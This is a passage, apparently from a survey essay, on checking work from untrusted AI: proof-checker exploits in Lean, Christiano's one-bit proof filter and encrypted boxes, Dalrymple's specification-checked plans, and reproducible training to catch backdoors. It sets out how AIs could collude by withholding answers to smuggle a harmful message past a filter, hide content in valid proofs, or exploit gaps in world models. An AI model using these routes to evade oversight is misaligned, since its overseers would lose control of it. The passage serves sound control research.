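The false proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that another programmer had written in a different language. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the kernel's bug, and the proof exploited both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A single file can therefore defeat two independent checkers, although using two is still much better than using one.

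Some people suggested restricting the part of Lean through which the invalid definition had entered. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could bypass that part by writing the compiled proof file directly, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself, wherever they come from. This seems right for any check on a hostile producer, since the inspector can't assume the producer used the normal tools.

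The software around the kernel can also fail. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a very short file that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem, which Claude had needed 13 million lines to prove. The file exploited a flaw in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel's logic.

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with several kernels inside a sandbox. Claude wrote one of these kernels, under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel can never accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which makes the argument slightly circular, and the compiler that builds the new kernel could still have bugs. So the developers also made a version in another programming language, reasoning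 that two compilers are unlikely to share a bug.

An AI system wrote part of the trusted base. This is less alarming here than it would normally be, because people can read the short statement of what the kernel guarantees and have other programs check the proof.

### A valid proof can carry a message

A proof that passes a perfect checker can still be unsafe to read, because most theorems have many valid proofs and the producer chooses which one to send. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) imagined an extremely intelligent AI that wants to destroy civilisation. If people asked it for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it could send a valid one that also contained an encoded threat or a persuasive message.

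Christiano's solution was to keep the proof inside a filter. The AI submits a proof, the filter checks it, and people see only a "yes" or "no" after exactly ten minutes, so the AI can't send a message through its timing. The AI can't cause a false "yes", because the filter gives that answer only if the proof is valid. It can cause a false "no" by withholding a proof, so Christiano assumed that people would destroy every AI that got a "no" and release every AI that got a "yes" to somewhere it could do no harm. He also assumed that each AI would care about its own release more than anything else.

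People can recover a whole answer from such replies by putting each question to a different new AI. Suppose the AIs can find two valid answers, 0110 and 1011, and no shorter ones.

| Question | Reply | What people now know |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a valid answer of 1 bit? | No | |
| Of 2 bits? | No | |
| Of 3 bits? | No | |
| Of 4 bits? | Yes | It has 4 bits |
| Does one begin with 0? | Yes | 0 |
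| With 00? | No | 01 |
| With 010? | No | 011 |
| Is 0110 valid? | Yes | 0110 |

This takes two questions per bit, so four bits take eight. The result is the first of the shortest answers in numerical order, so no AI has chosen it. Christiano also outlined a faster method that would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. It adds random conditions until only one valid answer is left, and then the filter can release that answer in full.

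The method depends on every AI answering honestly, and Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The AIs can coordinate without communicating, because each can work out what the others would do in its position. For example, if the answer 0110 is harmless but 1011 contains a dangerous message, the AIs could all adopt a policy of withholding 0110. When people asked one AI about answers beginning with 0, the result would be "no", that AI would be destroyed, and the remaining questions would lead to 1011.

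Christiano at first argued that no AI would sacrifice itself, since it could gain nothing afterwards. A commenter replied that each AI might commit to a policy of self-sacrifice before knowing whether it would be the one to lose. Christiano also acknowledged that nobody could prove how a rational agent would behave in such a situation. For example, an AI might refuse its reward because it suspected it was in a simulation.

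The one-bit filter still works even if the AIs cooperate, because each reply carries only one bit. Problems arise when many replies are combined. A question with only one possible answer avoids this, because the AIs can withhold the answer but can't substitute another.

The filter also has to be free of exploitable bugs. When a commenter raised this in 2010, one person replied that bug-free proof checkers already existed, while another thought that very good software had about one error per 10,000 lines. What happened with Lean in 2026 supports the more cautious view, at least for a checker with many features.

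### Running an AI under encryption

An AI behind a filter still runs on a physical computer, which gives off heat and radio waves that a superintelligence might be able to exploit. Christiano's earlier post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed to prevent this with *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer would run both the AI and the filter in encrypted form. The key holder would first decrypt one bit showing whether the output had passed the filter, and would decrypt the output only if it had.

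If an outsider could detect any effect of the AI's activity, they could use it to distinguish the encrypted AI from a harmless encrypted program. The encryption is supposed to make this infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard. The key has to stay well away from the AI, and the guarantee ends when somebody reads the output.

Christiano hoped that the AI would design a successor and prove it friendly, meaning it would reliably act in people's interests. Yudkowsky thought people were very unlikely to reach a point where they could check such a proof and build a hostile superintelligence, but could not build a friendly one themselves. He had in mind proofs that a fairly simple AI would preserve its trusted programmers' good intentions as it repeatedly modified itself. Certifying a finished mind from a hostile source would take considerably stronger methods.

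Christiano answered that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. He said people would need only a formal language in which they could define friendliness, but conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem. The proofs of 2026 support his point that AI can write proofs far beyond what people could produce by hand. But they concern easily stated properties such as not crashing, and nobody has a formal definition of friendliness.

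Fully homomorphic encryption is also slow. It makes computing an estimated thousand to a million times slower, so an hour of work would take between six weeks and 114 years. Under optimistic assumptions, specialized chips and better methods might reduce the slowdown to between ten and a hundred times, which would still be too slow for training a leading model.

*A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (2026) suggests *secure multi-party computation*, which splits the program and its data among several parties' computers so that no party learns anything about either. To share the number 7, the owner might pick a random line that equals 7 where x is 0, such as 7 + 3x, and give three parties its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two parties can reconstruct the line and find the 7. One value alone reveals nothing if the arithmetic uses numbers that wrap around,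 as it does in real systems. The parties can add two secret numbers by adding their shares, but multiplication requires extra messages between them.

This method doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard. It relies instead on the parties and their computers following the rules and not pooling their shares. In a small demonstration, it slowed the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, by a factor of only about three, with each step taking around a second. Other estimates of the overhead are a hundredfold or more, depending on the protocol and the network.

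### Checking the specification of a plan

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a way to accept plans that are too complicated for people to understand. People, with help from AI systems no smarter than they are, would write and audit a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what must not happen in it. A much more capable AI would then produce a plan with a proof that it meets the specification, and a verified checker would accept or reject it. Dalrymple reasons that scientific principles and requirements are usually far simpler than engineering blueprints.

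For the plan to prevent blackouts, the engineers would read a model of the grid and a requirement such as "in any year, the chance that a million homes lose power for a day is below 1%", rather than try to understand the new software at 400 substations. Dalrymple would also limit the complexity of plans, to leave little room for hidden content, and have each system shut down after a fixed time. The specification would describe the absence of a catastrophe and a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than everything people value.

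Critics of such proposals reply that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that part of its landing system was free of certain kinds of design errors, but this did not show that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50% chance of failure only to about 40%.

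The critics think the most serious dangers are also the hardest to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A specification against mass manipulation would seem to need a formal description of how people react to an argument, and no one has one.

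Dalrymple accepts that modelling the world is the hard part, and has put the chance that the approach works in time at about 30%. He thinks the model can be inexact. It can allow for a wide range of possibilities, including very uncertain human behaviour, and the proof can give an upper limit on the chance of disaster across that range. If the limit is too high to be useful, people reject the plan and lose only the effort.

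That protects people only if the real world falls within the model's range. A hostile AI would look for a plan that is safe everywhere in the model but dangerous in reality because of something the model omits, such as a strike at the maintenance firm. A broader model leaves fewer such gaps but makes it harder to prove that any useful plan is safe. A good compromise may exist for a narrow task with well-understood physics, but the critics seem right that nobody is close to one for a plan that affects a whole society.

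### Repeating a training run

Inspectors can check a language model's weights without reading them by repeating the producer's training on a trusted machine, from the same known data, code and random numbers. If they get exactly the same weights, nobody altered the weights after training. This check is the equivalent of a reproducible build for software. Inspectors can't rely on a proof about the weights instead, because no one can write a specification that separates a clean model from one with a backdoor.

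Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. With three-digit rounding, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the differences grow over thousands of training steps. If the inspectors accept weights that are merely close, a backdoor might fit within the difference they allow.

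In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed how to remove these differences. The trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results at fixed points, and records which way it rounded the borderline cases so that an inspector can round them the same way. Their method reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Leading models are far larger and train on thousands of chips at once, which makes exact repetition much harder.

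Repeating the whole training run takes as much computation as the original, and anyone who can do that might as well use the retrained model. It takes less computation to save the weights at regular intervals, store a fingerprint of each copy where the trainer can't change it, and repeat only some of the intervals. If inspectors repeat ten of 100 intervals at random and an attacker tampered with 20, the chance of catching at least one is about 90%. If the attacker needed to tamper with only one, the chance is 10%.

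The laboratory with the break-in has an advantage because it knows which days to suspect. Suppose the run took 90 days and the intruders were there from day 20 to day 28. The engineers could start from the copy saved before day 20 and repeat nine days of training on clean machines. If the result exactly matched the copy saved at the end of day 28, they could keep the 62 days of later work, provided the intruders left nothing behind that affected it. This would work only if the laboratory had made its training exactly repeatable before the break-in, and few laboratories would have had a reason to accept the extra cost.

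An exact match shows that the data, code and random numbers produced the weights, but any of these could contain the attack. If the intruders added poisoned examples to the data, repeating the training faithfully would reproduce the backdoor. The engineers would therefore have to use data and code from a backup made before the break-in, and random numbers that the intruders could not have chosen.

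A trainer can also give a cryptographic proof that it trained the model correctly, which an inspector can check without repeating any of the training or seeing the data. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system, Kaizen, whose proofs take about 130 milliseconds to check. But for an image model with 10 million weights, producing the proof took about 15 minutes for each training step. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and Microsoft tested its backdoor detector on models with up to 1,400 times as many weights.
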